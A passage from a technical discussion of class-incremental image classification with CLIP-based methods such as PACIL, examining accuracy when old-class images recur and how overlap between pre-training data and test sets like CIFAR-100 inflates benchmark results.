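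Real data streams also include images from old classes, which match none of the current task's class names. When half the images in each task after the first came from earlier tasks, PACIL's accuracy after the last of ten tasks fell to 40.58% on the aircraft dataset and 80.95% on CIFAR-100.

Better labels would not remove every error, since PACIL still misclassifies 38% of the aircraft images and 54% of the ObjectNet images when all labels are correct. Classes that a frozen encoder fails to separate stay confused, except where random features can separate them. *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) also names incompatible features as one limit on closed-form methods.

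### Overlap with the pre-training data

CLIP reached 71.38% accuracy on CIFAR-100 before training on any task, so most of the learning this benchmark is meant to measure had already happened in pre-training. This could be because the pre-training data contained copies of the test images, or merely other pictures of the same classes.

Copies of test images in the pre-training data seem to be a limited problem for the original CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced it, searched for duplicates of 35 test datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%, with none in nine of them. Even if CLIP got every duplicated image right only because of the copy, this would raise accuracy on the median dataset by at most 2.2 points. The figure doesn't apply to versions trained on other data, such as the one in Tang and colleagues' main table.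 *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that an open version of CLIP was about 14 points more accurate on ImageNet test images with near-identical copies in the pre-training data than on those without. Copying may not explain all of that difference, because widely circulated pictures may be easier to classify anyway.

Overlap between classes is much harder to avoid, since captioned photographs from the web are bound to include most of the everyday objects in CIFAR-100. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) removed it by hand, at least for ImageNet, by dropping the 389 of 1,000 classes that matched or resembled classes in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet and pre-training a vision transformer on the other 611. Averaged over five experiments, the final accuracy of the replay method DER++ rose from 46.88% without pre-training to 66.89% with this network, and that of PASS rose from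 32.42% to 68.25%. So pre-training helps a great deal even when the encoder hasn't seen the test classes. The list of removed classes isn't public and had to be requested for a similar check in *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025).

The N2L and PACIL comparisons include no such filtered version, and one would be awkward to build because CLIP can only label a class whose name it has learned. Semi-IPC reached 65.29% on ten-task CIFAR-100 with five labels per class and an encoder that had never seen the test classes, so its result is not directly comparable with PACIL's 82.71%. The lower score may be the better estimate of how such a system would do on classes that are new to the encoder.

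Chen, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CLDyB*, argue that strong encoders have also saturated the standard benchmarks. They search for task sequences on which existing methods do badly and test on those. Harder sequences bring back some of the differences between methods, but the encoder's pretraining may still have included the classes being tested.
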